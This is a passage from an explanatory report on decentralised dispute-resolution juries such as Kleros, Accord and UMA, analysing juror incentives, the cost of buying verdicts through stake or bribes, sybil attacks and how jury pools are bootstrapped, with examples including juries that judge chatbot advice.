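Even without a chatbot, jurors can agree by taking the same shortcut. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) give the example of students grading each other's essays, who can agree by judging them by length. The researchers proved that without advance knowledge of how people's observations are related, no peer-prediction scheme can guarantee that careful grading always pays best. Such a scheme can't distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about length.

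Their solution is to have a trusted person, such as a teaching assistant, grade a random sample. Students earn more for matching the trusted grade when there is one, and receive a fixed reward otherwise. Careful work pays if the chance of a check is at least:

cost of effort ÷ (careful juror's average reward when checked − lazy juror's average reward when checked)

Suppose careful work costs a juror $2 in effort, and a juror whose case is checked earns $50 for matching a trusted answer. A careful juror matches 90% of the time and a lazy one 50%, so their average rewards in checked cases are $45 and $25. The organisers need to check at least 10% of cases for that $20 difference to cover the $2 cost of effort.

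Gao and colleagues found that adding peer prediction increases the number of checks needed. Suppose jurors also earn $10 for matching another juror on unchecked cases, and everyone else judges by length. Someone who starts reading carefully will match the others only half the time, losing an average of $5 per unchecked case. That person's effort is then worthwhile only if at least 28% of cases are checked. Even if the whole group could switch together, careful work would pay them better only with checks on about 17% of cases, because careful jurors sometimes disagree and miss the $10 they would always earn if they all judged by length.

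Gao and colleagues proved that the fixed reward needs no more checks than any of the peer-prediction schemes they examined. They assumed that organisers don't mind how much reward they give out, which makes more sense for grades than for money. They also report that a scheme of this kind worked well over three years in a large class.

Trusted answers are hard to find when a jury judges AI outputs. A register can supply them for some questions of fact, and organisers can mix those cases in with the rest so that jurors don't recognise them. For questions of value, the jury's verdict may be the only standard. Organisers could use experts' answers instead, but Deep Funding struggled to find enough willing experts, and jurors would then earn money for predicting the experts' opinions.

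*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes a check that needs no correct answer. People who compare AI responses judge a random subset twice, and the organisers see whether their answers match. This catches people who click at random, but someone who always prefers the longer response will pass.

Organisers can also have the jurors' reasoning assessed. *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues, 2025) proposes that jurors deposit money and explain their verdicts in writing, and that randomly chosen outside reviewers rate the explanations anonymously. Jurors who vote on time and get an average rating of at least "neutral" get their deposit back, even if they were in the minority. This protects a well-argued dissent if the reviewers can recognise one. But reviewers who think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania may give a bad rating to the juror who answered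 Harrisburg, and a chatbot can write a plausible explanation for either side.

### Can a sense of duty replace the incentive?

The argument that jurors paid a flat fee will vote at random assumes that they don't care about the ruling. A juror who does care may read the evidence without being paid to, and a flat fee lets them vote for an unpopular answer without losing money. Deep Funding's jurors, for example, compared projects without pay.

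Jurors who care about the ruling have more reason to read the evidence on a small jury, because their vote is more likely to decide the outcome. Suppose a juror values the effort of reading at $2, reading raises their chance of being right from 50% to 70%, and each of the other jurors is right 70% of the time. On a jury of three, the other two split evenly in 42% of cases, so reading improves the chance of a correct ruling by 8.4 percentage points. That is worth the effort if the juror values a correct ruling at about $24 or more. On a jury of 31, the other jurors split evenly only about 1% of the time, so the juror would have to value a correct ruling at nearly $950.

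People may also work hard because they take pride in doing the job well or don't want to look careless. Those motives are probably stronger for a named juror who has to explain a decision to 11 others in a room than for an anonymous one at home judging their 200th chatbot answer of the day. Organisers could give each juror fewer cases and keep panels small so that every vote matters, but smaller panels are easier to bribe because there are fewer votes to buy.

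## What does it cost to buy a verdict?

Someone who wants a particular verdict can fill the jury with their own accounts or pay the people already on it. A jury is safe from them only if the cheaper of these two methods costs more than the verdict is worth to them.

### Buying seats

Blockchain courts draw jurors in proportion to stake, so an attacker can buy tokens, spread them over many accounts and wait for the court to draw some of them. If the attacker holds a share *q* of the stake, the chance of getting a majority on a panel of *N* jurors is approximately:

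Σ C(*N*, *k*) *q*<sup>*k*</sup> (1 − *q*)<sup>*N* − *k*</sup>

The sum covers every possible majority, from *k* = (*N* + 1)/2 seats to *k* = *N*, and C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* seats out of *N*. With 30% of the stake and three jurors, the sum is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%.

| Attacker's share of the stake | Majority of 3 jurors | Majority of 31 jurors |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.6% | 1% |
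| 40% | 35% | 13% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 87% |

Appeals to larger panels therefore protect a court against someone with less than half the stake but help someone with more than half. Someone with exactly half has an even chance of winning, whatever the panel's size.

The formula assumes that all the other jurors vote correctly. If they are right only 80% of the time, an attacker with 30% of the stake gets the wrong ruling from 41% of three-juror panels and about 25% of 31-juror panels. If the others are right less than about 71% of the time, most votes will be wrong on average, and a larger panel makes the attacker more likely to win.

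Suppose the other jurors in a pool have staked 500,000 tokens worth 10 cents each. An attacker would need about 214,000 tokens ($21,400) to hold 30% of the stake and 500,000 tokens ($50,000) to hold half. Buying that many would push up the price, and the attacker may not find half the tokens for sale, as Lesaege, George and Ast point out in *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2* (2021).

But the attacker still owns the tokens afterwards, and a failed attempt costs little because the court penalises only the seats it drew. *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) describes this weakness in many blockchain designs, which resist attackers up to a certain size but can be attacked for free by anyone big enough to succeed.

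The attacker mainly risks a fall in the token's price. *Accord* relies on this risk, predicting that a captured pool's token will collapse in price while the attacker still holds it. That is plausible if the token's value depends on the court. But a pool that used USDC as stake would lose this protection, because USDC would still be worth a dollar after the pool lost its reputation.

### Bribing one panel or all four

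Suppose the developer in the earlier escrow example did deliver the website, but the client wants to bribe jurors to vote for a refund anyway. A juror who sells their vote gives up at least the fee *f* and, if the final ruling goes the other way, loses the penalty *λ*. The client therefore has to offer each juror at least *f* + *λ*.

A majority of three jurors is two. If the developer appeals every time, the client must also buy four jurors out of seven, eight out of 15 and 16 out of 31. That makes 30 jurors in all, so holding the verdict to the end costs at least:

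30 × (*f* + *λ*)

In the example, the fee is 5 USDC and the penalty is 200 units of the staked token. If that token is USDC, buying the verdict costs at least 30 × 205 = 6,150 USDC, about three times the 2,000 USDC in dispute. However, a penalty of 200 USDC is 40 times the fee, and Schuh suggests a penalty of two to ten times the fee.

| Penalty | First panel only | All four panels |
|---|---|---|
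| 20 USDC | 50 USDC | 750 USDC |
| 50 USDC | 110 USDC | 1,650 USDC |
| 200 USDC | 410 USDC | 6,150 USDC |

Even with a penalty of 50 USDC, the top of the suggested range, the client could buy all four panels for less than the amount in dispute. The penalty would have to be about 62 USDC before the bribes cost 2,000 USDC. A pool could set it that high, but heavy penalties also put off honest jurors.

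Bribing the first panel alone costs very little at any of these penalties. The court's safety therefore depends on the developer noticing the wrong ruling, having the money to appeal and wanting to do so. Schuh acknowledges that nothing forces the loser to appeal and that the attacker can pay them not to. If the developer thinks a 40 USDC appeal has a 70% chance of recovering the 2,000 USDC, the appeal is worth about 1,360 USDC to them. The client could pay the developer 1,400 USDC not to appeal, bribe two jurors for a total of 110 USDC and come out 490 USDC ahead. If the developer expected the client to bribe the next panel too, they would accept less.

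A rich party can sometimes win without bribing anyone. Kleros requires both sides to deposit money for an appeal, so the richer side can keep appealing until the other runs out of money, unless outsiders step in to pay.

Some wrong verdicts harm no single person enough to prompt an appeal. A librarian whose village library is wrongly rejected by the foundation's jury has a reason to appeal, but if bribed jurors approve a fraudulent application for $50,000, the loss is spread over almost 10,000 other applicants, at about $5 each. None of them would pay 75 USDC to appeal, so the foundation would have to pay for such appeals itself or reward people who bring them.

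Lesaege and colleagues expect a further cost to deter bribery in Kleros. If bribed jurors took over its General Court, the value of PNK would fall sharply, so the briber would also have to compensate token holders for that loss. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) gives a reason to doubt this. The paper is about miners, who run some blockchains, but its reasoning also applies to jurors. Someone with a small share of the power barely changes an attack's chance of success, so a briber only has to pay them for that small change. Suppose a successful attack would reduce the value of a juror's tokens by $100. If the juror's vote makes success one percentage point more likely, selling it costs them $1 on average.

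### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

Andrew Miller's p + epsilon attack on SchellingCoin can cost even less, because the briber promises to pay jurors only if the bribe fails to change the verdict.

Suppose a court pays $5 to jurors who vote with the majority and nothing to the rest. The right answer is "release". The client promises $6 to everyone who votes "refund" if "release" wins anyway, and puts the money into a smart contract so that jurors can rely on the promise. A juror then faces these payments:

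| | Juror votes "release" | Juror votes "refund" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority votes "release" | $5 | $6, from the client |
| Majority votes "refund" | $0 | $5 |

Voting "refund" pays better in both cases. If all the jurors care only about money, they will vote "refund", and the client will get the verdict without paying anyone. This holds even if they expect the attack to fail, because the client has taken on that risk. The attack is named after the promised payment, which is the normal reward *p* plus a small extra amount, epsilon.

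In 2015 Buterin considered several defences, including letting a later vote decide who gets paid for an earlier one. An attacker would then have to corrupt every later vote as well. But if jurors expected the attacker to succeed in some future vote, even by paying everyone in full, they would have a reason to cooperate with the attacker in every earlier vote.

Buterin preferred an idea from Paul Sztorc, who had designed a similar system. Jurors put down large deposits, and the closer the vote, the more the minority loses. The attack still works in theory, but the promised bribe now has to exceed the deposit, so only someone who can show they have a lot of money can make a credible offer.

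Jurors might also try to exploit the briber by splitting their votes. If six of 11 vote "release" and five vote "refund", the six earn $5 each from the court and the five earn $6 each from the client. But jurors who can't check on each other would each prefer the $6, and if too many switch to "refund", the client wins and pays nothing. Lesaege and colleagues mention vote splitting as a response to the attack, although Buterin had already explained why it tends to break down.

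Buterin also noted that Bitcoin-style mining is open to the same attack but has survived, perhaps because enough participants are altruistic. Courts like Kleros might therefore work in practice even if they are "not perfectly sound in theory".

*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that even a simple vote without such defences may be somewhat resistant to bribery, partly because the other side can bid too. If the developer promised $6 to everyone who voted "release" and lost, jurors would earn most by being in the minority, whichever side that was, so neither briber could count on getting the verdict for free.

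### What jurors did when offered the bribe

Kleros tested some of this in a 2018 pilot. Jurors decided which pictures belonged on a list of "doges", a meme based on a Shiba Inu dog, and attackers tried to get cat pictures onto the list. In Kleros' *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2*, William George analyses seven disputes in which smart contracts offered jurors p + epsilon bribes.

George argues that the "lone voice of reason" effect makes the attack expensive to set up. With a $5 fee and a $20 penalty, the only juror on a panel of 15 to refuse the bribe would get $355 if an appeal reversed the ruling. To stop anyone from holding out, the briber has to promise each of the 15 jurors about that much, which means locking up more than $5,000. The amount grows roughly with the square of the panel's size. The briber gets the money back if the attack works, but needs to have it up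 front.

An attacker can avoid most of this cost by offering the bribe only to whichever panel turns out to be last. Someone did this in one of the disputes, which went through all five appeals the pilot allowed. Jurors on earlier panels couldn't be sure of the money because their verdict could be appealed, but those on the sixth knew that no further appeal was possible. Only 24 of the 122 votes on that panel were for the outcome the briber wanted.

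When the bribe was guaranteed, about a fifth of all votes favoured the briber. The attackers won a few early rounds. In one case, the second panel voted 2–1 for the briber, a community member appealed, and the third panel, which was offered no bribe, voted 14–0 against the briber.

These results are encouraging but limited. George calculated that the chance of seeing so few corrupt votes would be under one in a million if half the tokens belonged to people willing to take the bribe. But the calculation treats the votes as independent, and only 49 accounts had staked tokens in the pilot. Most jurors who faced several bribes either always took them or always refused, so the votes reflect the habits of a few dozen people. In the disputed case with six panels, jurors voted for the briber more often in rounds three to five (30 of 99 votes), when the payment was uncertain, than in the last round,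 when it was certain. This suggests many of them weren't working through the payoff table.

George thinks the jurors may have been unusually loyal, since people who joined a pilot wanted Kleros to succeed. Understanding the bribe also took effort, and jurors had to trust that an attacker's smart contract contained no trick. Several said the bribes were too small. The pilot therefore doesn't show what jurors would do if someone offered them hundreds of dollars.

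### Why sealed votes don't stop bribery

A briber who pays for individual votes needs to know how each juror voted. Under commit-reveal, jurors first submit only a hash of their vote, but they can still prove how they voted. A juror can privately send the briber their vote and salt, and the briber can check that these produce the published hash. After the reveal, everyone can see every vote.

Kleros's design lets jurors replace their sealed vote until the voting period ends, so early proof of a vote may not show the juror's final choice. But jurors can commit to a vote in other ways, such as putting money into a smart contract that destroys it if they vote differently.

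Schuh may later add a bounty to Accord for anyone who reports a juror's vote and salt before the reveal. The reported juror would lose stake. This would make it risky for jurors to send proof of their vote to a briber, who could report them and collect the bounty instead of paying the bribe. The bounty wouldn't affect bribes paid after the reveal, when the vote and salt are no longer secret.

Receipt-free voting goes further by preventing voters from proving how they voted, even if they want to. A juror could take the client's money, vote for the developer and claim to have voted for the client, so the client would have little reason to pay. MACI, the encrypted voting system that Buterin wants for preference-setting bodies, is designed to provide this protection.

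Secret voting is difficult to combine with paying jurors for agreement. As Lesaege and colleagues note, jurors' pay depends on how they voted, so the payment can reveal the vote. If the ruling is "release" and a juror loses stake, the briber knows that the juror voted "refund". A flat fee would prevent this, but it would also remove the financial reason to read the evidence. Paying jurors one combined amount for many cases would make any single vote harder to work out, though a juror who matched every ruling could still use the total to prove all of their votes.

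Even if votes are perfectly secret, one kind of bribe is still possible, because a briber can see who won. The client could promise all three jurors $200 each if the ruling is "refund", and no juror would have to prove how they voted. If a juror thinks each of the other two has a 20% chance of voting "refund", their own vote decides the case 32% of the time, so voting "refund" raises their expected payment by $64. The same promise is much less effective on a large panel, where one vote rarely decides the result.

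### Giving a briber less to win

Designers can also make bribery unprofitable by reducing what each verdict is worth. If a panel of three awards the foundation's whole $1 million fund to one applicant, an applicant can win the money by buying two votes at 55 USDC each. If the foundation instead divides the fund among its 10,000 applicants and a separate random panel decides each grant, two votes cost $110, more than the average grant of $100.

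Spreading the money over many decisions doesn't help if a few people still influence all of them. In distilled human judgement, a few hundred verdicts affect every grant. A briber would have gained far more by buying the most influential juror in the Deep Funding pilot than by buying one vote on a $100 grant. Organisers need to limit how much any juror can move the overall result, for example by giving each juror only a few comparisons and reducing the effect of extreme answers.

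Human juries can limit how much money a DAO vote releases. In *Bounding Collusion in Capital Allocation DAOs via Subjective Human Oracles*, local volunteers inspect an animal shelter before the DAO votes on its grant. If the shelter asks for $500,000 and the median inspector thinks it can use only $12,000, the DAO can't award more than $12,000, however many voting tokens the shelter has bought.

One reply to the proposal pointed out that this moves the problem from the voters to the inspectors. Taking the median removes the effect of one dishonest inspector, but a large enough grant can pay for bribes to a majority of them. The reply suggested that inspectors post a bond, which they lose if someone later shows that their report was false. A false report then pays only if the bribe is larger than the bond multiplied by the chance of getting caught. With a $5,000 bribe and a 50% chance of getting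 caught, the bond would have to be more than $10,000.

The proposal's author answered that a bond of that size would exclude honest volunteers in poorer countries, and suggested publishing the time of each inspection so that anyone nearby could come and take photographs. Another participant suggested paying a random delivery worker $15 to photograph the shelter, following instructions given on the spot. Both ideas make bribery harder because the applicant doesn't know whom to pay, but they work only if someone turns up and the fraud is visible in a photograph.

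### When token holders vote instead

The best-known disputes over a purchased or biased verdict come from UMA, an oracle that settles disputed bets on the prediction market Polymarket. Anyone can propose an outcome by depositing a bond, which was $750 in the first case below, and anyone can challenge the proposal. If the dispute continues, it goes to a vote of token holders rather than a jury.

In March 2025, Polymarket had a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with President Donald Trump before April. The price of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between March 24 and 25, although Ukraine and the US had reached no agreement, according to Malwa (2025), in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*. Many users blamed a large holder of UMA tokens. According to *Accord*, that holder had about 25% of UMA's voting power and changed the outcome.

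A quarter of the votes isn't a majority, so other voters must have stayed away or also voted "yes". If a court had drawn a jury and all the other jurors had voted correctly, someone with 25% of the stake would have controlled a three-person panel about 16% of the time and a 31-person panel well under 1%.

The attack, if it was one, doesn't appear to have made much money. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* reports that the voter's tokens would have cost more than $2 million, while the market's largest winner made about $55,000. The attack could still have been profitable, because the voter kept the tokens and could use them again, and one person can bet from several accounts.

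UMA's supporters denied that this was a governance attack. Polymarket said the market had settled too early but refused refunds because it did not consider this a "market failure". It also stood by UMA's voting process. The University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs quote UMA's rule that the "correct vote is determined by majority consensus", which makes the majority's answer correct by definition, even if someone bought the votes.

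Polymarket promised clearer rules and said it would work with UMA on better monitoring (Agrawal, 2025, *Polymarket and UMA to Strengthen Monitoring Systems After ‘Ukraine Rare Earth’ Incident*). Monitoring might detect a large holder sooner, but it doesn't change how many votes that holder has. The Oxford post shows that in June 2026 UMA was still rewarding voters for siding with the majority.

A few months after the mineral deal dispute, UMA's voters had to decide whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky had worn a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025. Zelensky had attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that the pieces didn't match or that he wore no tie. The market had more than $200 million in trading volume, according to Wen, Zhou and Huang's *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026).

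UMA's voters settled on "no". Traders complained that a few large holders had too much power and that the decision was subjective. UMA co-founder Hart Lambur rejected claims of manipulation. This case is weaker evidence of capture than the mineral deal, because people could honestly disagree about the outfit. A randomly drawn jury would have faced the same vague question. But when a few holders control a large share of the votes and may also have placed bets, the losing traders can't tell whether the decision was honest or bought.

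### The most a court or oracle can safely guard

*Accord* tells applications not to file disputes worth more than the cost of the cheaper of the two attacks, buying stake or bribing jurors. In the pool described earlier, half the stake costs $50,000, but with a $20 penalty, bribing all four panels costs only 750 USDC. This limit is well below the 2,000 USDC in Schuh's example, and it would be lower still if the loser couldn't afford to appeal or if a p + epsilon attack worked.

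Even a dispute below the ceiling may not be safe, because an attacker who buys half the stake can use it in every open case at once. If half the stake cost $50,000 and the pool had 100 open disputes worth $700 each, the attacker could influence $70,000 of rulings. Designers therefore have to compare the cost of half the stake with the total value of the open disputes, and the cost of bribery with the value of each one.

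A token-voting oracle such as UMA has a similar limit. Buterin points out that attacking it can never cost more than all its tokens are worth. He adds, as quoted by The Block, that such an oracle "cannot secure assets without extracting rent higher than the discount rate", which is the yearly return that investors expect.

Suppose an oracle guards $200 million, so its tokens must be worth at least $200 million. If investors want a return of 5% a year, they will value the tokens that highly only if they expect them to earn about $10 million a year. The oracle's users would have to pay that money, which is 5% of what it guards, every year. Since an attacker needs only half the tokens to control the vote, a safer oracle would need tokens worth $400 million and would cost its users 10% a year. If the oracle charges less, its tokens may be worth too little to protect the money it guards.

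## Who admits the first jurors?

The cost of buying a verdict depends on who is in the jury pool. Before any jury exists, somebody has to recruit the first jurors, write the rules they apply and decide what question they answer. This is the bootstrapping problem. People trust a jury because they think its pool is sound, so they first have to trust whoever built the pool.

Suppose a health service uses a chatbot to tell patients whether they need a doctor, and wants a pool of 500 people to judge the chatbot's advice, such as telling a man with chest pain to rest at home. The company that sells the chatbot offers to recruit the jurors, but it would benefit from lenient ones. A medical association also offers, but its members might lose work to the chatbot.

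### Five ways to fill the pool

| Way to join | What it assumes | Whom it excludes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit money | People with something to lose judge carefully | People who can't spare the deposit | A rich buyer takes most of the seats |
| Prove you are a unique person | One seat per person makes a pool fair | People who can't or won't supply the proof | Someone pays real people for the use of their accounts |
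| Hold a credential | The issuer can tell who is competent | Anyone the issuer turns down, and most patients | The issuer certifies the wrong people |
| Accept the founders' invitation | The founders choose fairly | Strangers and critics | The jurors share the founders' interests |
| Win a lottery among people on an official register | Those who accept resemble those who refuse | People missing from the register | Volunteers with strong views fill the pool |

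Kleros began by requiring deposits from jurors, and sold its token to the public in July 2018. But as *Accord* puts it, "Stake admits keys, not qualifications". One person can hold the keys to many accounts, and jurors need not know anything about chest pain. The deposit can also keep out good jurors. *On PoHs ugly judicial underbelly and a way forward*, a forum post by a critic of Kleros, put the minimum stake at 8,700 PNK when 1,000 PNK were worth about $30. A retired nurse might not want to put roughly $260 into a cryptocurrency.

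If the health service scrapped the deposit and gave every account an equal chance of selection, one party could pose as many people, which is called a sybil attack. If there were 500 honest members, the chatbot company could open 500 accounts and control half the pool. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* argues for replacing votes tied to computing power or money with proof of personhood, meaning systems that recognise unique human beings.

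With proof of personhood, the company would need 500 different people to control half the pool. It might still find them. Paying each of them $20 to register and hand over their key would cost $10,000, and every photo and video would show a real, distinct person.

Combining proof of personhood with deposits makes an attack harder than either check alone, because the attacker has to get false identities onto the register and also buy tokens. Kleros analysed a draw that is weighted by stake but gives each registered person at most one seat on a panel. An attacker with one identity can't win a majority, however many tokens they own. If they obtain many false identities, though, the limit slightly reduces the stake they need. Suppose a few honest large holders own 20% of the stake and the other honest jurors each own very little. Each large holder drops out of the draw after filling one seat,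 while the attacker can keep filling seats with other false identities. The attacker then needs about 40% of the stake, instead of 50%, to expect half the seats on a large panel.

Inviting jurors is the quickest method, and Deep Funding's organisers used it for their pilot. The health service could phone 20 doctors and 20 patient representatives it respects and have a pool within a week. But it would probably leave out critics, such as a doctor who has complained about the chatbot in the newspapers. If it published the list of people it invited and its reasons for choosing them, others could at least notice who was missing.

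A lottery among everyone on the health service's patient list avoids that problem. Ordinary courts similarly draw jurors from official lists of citizens, but they can compel people to serve, whereas patients can decline. If 30% of patients distrust AI and they are twice as likely as the others to accept, they will fill about 46% of the pool. The organisers can balance the pool by characteristics such as age, sex and region, but somebody has to choose those characteristics, and balancing them won't correct the skew if distrustful patients are spread evenly across the groups.

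The best way to choose jurors depends on the question they must answer. Clinicians are better placed to say whether the man's symptoms called for an ambulance. But patients drawn by lot have a better claim than doctors to decide how many unnecessary ambulance trips are worth one life saved, because that is a question of value.

### What a credential can't guarantee

When an Accord pool requires a credential, its creator names the issuers the pool will accept. The program checks the credential when a juror joins the pool and again when they take a seat, so a doctor who has lost their licence can't serve on new panels once the issuer revokes the credential. Jurors may also be able to prove they are licensed without revealing their names, which would help doctors who work for the health service and fear its reaction to a critical verdict.

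The health service then has to trust the medical association instead of each juror's word. Accord's paper says the trust "moves but does not shrink". A careless or corrupt issuer can certify unsuitable people, and a hostile one can refuse good candidates. If an issuer stops operating, the pool slowly empties as credentials expire. The creator can't change the list of issuers later, so the health service would have to start a new pool if the association turned out to be corrupt.

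*Accord* argues that an issuer's failure can leave a pool without jurors but can't produce a wrong ruling, because the issuer plays no part in disputes. That is true of an issuer that goes offline, but a corrupt issuer can do more harm because the people it certifies will vote on disputes.

Even an honest issuer may certify the wrong qualities. A medical licence shows that someone passed exams and hasn't been struck off, but not that they can judge a chatbot's advice from a transcript, or that they will judge it fairly when chatbots compete with them.

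Requiring several credentials reduces reliance on any one of them but gives attackers another way to win seats. Kleros has studied draws that favour jurors with rare credentials, so that a panel contains different kinds of expertise. Under one such rule, each credential group's chance of a seat is proportional to the square root of its total stake. If honest doctors have staked 100 tokens, their weight is 10. Suppose an attacker with 50 tokens controls an online academy and invents two credentials, "patient safety expert" and "digital health expert". Staking 25 tokens under each gives each group a weight of 5, so the attacker has an even chance of getting each seat with only a third of the total stake.

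As a safeguard, Kleros suggests allowing appeals to a court that doesn't require credentials, whose jurors could overturn a ruling that clearly resulted from a takeover.

A court could also issue the credentials itself. *Economic Incentives and Souls in Schelling-point Based Oracles* (George, 2022) describes how Kleros could award credentials that then help determine who votes on later questions. *Enhancing Researcher Verification and Dispute Resolution in VitaDAO* proposes that a research-funding DAO check applicants' identities through a register that Kleros polices, keep their qualifications on a Kleros list and send disputes to Kleros jurors. All three safeguards depend on Kleros, so someone who captured the court could defeat them all.

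### A register and its court

The register in that proposal is Proof of Humanity, which Kleros and the Democracy Earth Foundation launched in 2021. Applicants submit a name, a photo, a short video and a deposit, and an existing member has to vouch for them, though the first members can't have had anyone to do so. Disputed applications go to Kleros's Humanity Court. The register attracted people partly by paying members a token called UBI, short for universal basic income. It had over 17,000 registrants within two years, according to *Proof of Humanity* (Cossar, Merk and colleagues, 2024).

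Kleros jurors therefore decide who is registered as a person, and Kleros has wanted to use that register to determine who can be a juror. Kleros (2022) planned a voting system for version 2.0 that would give each registered person one vote. If attackers controlled such a jury, they could add fake people to the register, who would then qualify for later juries. An honest jury would keep fake people out and so help keep later juries honest, but this process can't create an honest pool of jurors in the first place.

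The arrangement at Kleros is only partly circular, because jurors in its original court qualify by staking tokens rather than by being on the register. But the register now helps to supply jurors. In January 2026, Kleros was giving PNK, the token jurors stake, to the first 10,000 people on the register's new version (Kleros, 2026).

Some members thought the arrangement gave Kleros a conflict of interest. In a forum post, the critic complained that jurors earned fees when applicants made trivial mistakes, such as a one-letter error in an address, and put applicants' total losses at about 80 ETH. The critic was on one side of a bitter dispute, and the design doesn't simply maximise fees, since unchallenged applications never reach a juror. Still, members who believed the court was treating them unfairly had no independent body to appeal to.

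The argument intensified over people who register on someone else's behalf. *HIP-55* (2022), one of the community's "Humanity Improvement Proposals", would have let jurors reject likely puppets without complete proof, because nobody can prove who holds another person's key. It said the register's most important characteristic was "sybil resistance, not inclusion". In an early vote, 59% supported taking it further. The critic feared that jurors would throw out poor people who had joined in groups and keep their deposits. The jury couldn't settle this dispute because it was about which rule jurors should apply.

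In November 2022 the community decided to split. *HIP-74* (clesaege.eth, santi.eth and Andrei, 2022) proposed creating two new registers that would recognise everyone on the old one, and giving each side half the money. The developers would freeze the old register by setting its dispute fee too high for anyone to pay.

The court was only one cause of the split. MEDLab's *Proof of Humanity DAO* (2026) attributes the split to the lack of a shared vision, disagreements between the two founding organisations, scattered chat groups and the collapse in the value of the UBI token. Cossar and colleagues found that weak democratic procedures made the divisions worse. Their research project, BlockchainGov, disclosed that the team had links to both sides. One member belonged to Kleros's research team and another had worked with the Democracy Earth Foundation.

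Eight months after the decision, nobody had carried out the split. In July 2023, *HIP-84* (drlorente97.eth, 2023) proposed abandoning it and won 91% of a preliminary vote. *HIP-85* later noted that the conditions for splitting were still unmet after more than 15 months, and suggested a six-month deadline. By April 2026, MEDLab could find only the version backed by Kleros still active.

In the meantime, an attacker tried to steal from the undivided treasury. Members vote online, and anyone can then put down a deposit and submit a list of payments that supposedly carries out the result. If someone submits a competing list, Kleros jurors choose between them. In late 2023 the attacker submitted a list that would have taken more than 46 ETH, almost the whole treasury. A member submitted a correct list, the jurors chose it, and the attacker lost a deposit of about 4.5 ETH, according to Kleros.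 The court worked well here, but the attempted theft was obvious and Kleros had no reason to side with the attacker, so the case doesn't show how the jurors would rule if the register's members voted to leave Kleros.

### What the jury doesn't control

Even with a perfect pool of jurors, whoever words the question can influence the answer. In the chest pain case, the company might ask whether the chatbot's advice was "reasonable given what the patient typed". The patient's family might ask whether a competent doctor would have asked about pain in the left arm. The same jurors could honestly answer yes to both questions, though the first answer favours the company and the second favours the family.

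In Accord, whoever files a dispute writes the question and selects the evidence. Checking the files against their hash won't reveal that the company left out the hospital's report. The pool's creator can appoint someone to change its fees, penalties and deadlines with 48 hours' notice, although open disputes keep their old terms. Enforcement depends on the program that receives the ruling, so a careless or dishonest developer can build one that ignores rulings.

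The company can also influence the results by choosing which conversations the jury might see. Suppose the chatbot has had 100,000 conversations, 2,000 of them about chest pain. Dangerous advice appears in 10% of those and 1% of the rest. If the company removes the chest pain conversations as "under separate review" before the draw, a random sample of the others will put the error rate at about 1%. The true rate is only slightly higher, at 1.18%, but the sample can't include any of the 200 dangerous conversations about chest pain. An outside body should therefore hold the full log and run the draw.

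Proof of Humanity's members fought over similar powers. Its Mission Board, which carried out decisions that software couldn't, claimed "broad power to interpret the rules of the DAO" in its *Special binding Mission Board Ratification*. Members later approved Lesaege's (2021) *HIP-34 Snapshot Proposers*, which aimed to stop the board from censoring proposals. It let more people put proposals to a vote and defined these people as administrators with no discretion to block any.

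### Earning trust in stages

The health service could start with advice about colds and insect bites, where a bad verdict does little harm. Lemon, an Argentine crypto company, does this with customer complaints. Customers can take a claim to Kleros only if Lemon's support team has rejected it and it is for a specific sum under $100, according to CriptoTendencias' *Lemon descentraliza la justicia en materia de consumo*. Kleros counted nearly 120 cases by early 2026 and says customers are highly satisfied. Small cases limit the damage while organisers find practical problems, but they are a poor test of honesty because a patient attacker will behave well until a verdict is worth bribing jurors for.

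Cases with known answers can test competence. If the health service requires candidates to get at least 16 out of 20 past cases right, someone who is right 90% of the time has a 96% chance of passing, and someone who guesses has less than a 1% chance. But whoever writes the answer key gains power over admission, and a skilled candidate who intends to take bribes will pass easily.

Courts in the Argentine province of Mendoza have tried several of these steps. Kleros jurors first decided a car accident dispute based on a real case. They were unanimous, agreed with the court's ruling and used similar legal reasoning, according to Kleros, but one case can't establish how reliable they are. In the next stage, jurors were to give written reasons, which a judge could adopt or override, in anonymised consumer and neighbourhood disputes. They heard three official cases in the department of Lavalle.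 Under the agreement with Poder Judicial de Mendoza (2024), the province's judiciary, the choice of cases takes into account their complexity and whether their evidence suits Kleros, so good results might not carry over to harder disputes. The agreement also provides for a later stage with trained local jurors, who would need a special token to join.

The use of credentials to admit jurors is also at an early stage. In February 2026, Kleros tested its first dispute restricted to jurors with a credential (Kleros, 2026). The next month, it reported that the test version of its court had resolved cases from the city of Junín, with only lawyers allowed as jurors (Kleros, 2026).

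Outside auditors have examined the software of Kleros's new court. An audit like this can find a bug in the jury draw, but it can't show whether the jurors are competent or whether any of them work for the chatbot company. To check those things, auditors would need the health service to let them inspect the membership list, the rejected applications and the full log of conversations.

Finally, the founders of a jury have a reason to run it fairly if they know its users can leave and take their cases elsewhere. Proof of Humanity shows how hard leaving can be even when both sides agree to it. The departing members had a vote in their favour and a promise of half the money, but they also needed developers, a working register and people willing to use it. A hospital that distrusted the medical jury could set up another if it had copies of the rules and past cases. Patients couldn't do that, so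 they would need the right to take a complaint to a regulator or an ordinary court.

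## How often is a jury right, and how many jurors does it take?

Even honest, well-chosen jurors can reach a verdict that differs from what the whole community would have said, or from the truth. If 60% of patients wrongly believe that antibiotics cure colds, a jury that agrees with them represents the patients well but is still mistaken. Adding jurors makes the verdict more likely to match the majority view, so it also makes a wrong verdict more likely when the majority is wrong.

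### Matching the whole community

A jury drawn at random works like a small opinion poll. If a share *p* of the community would support a proposal, the share of *n* jurors who support it will usually fall within this margin of *p*:

*z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

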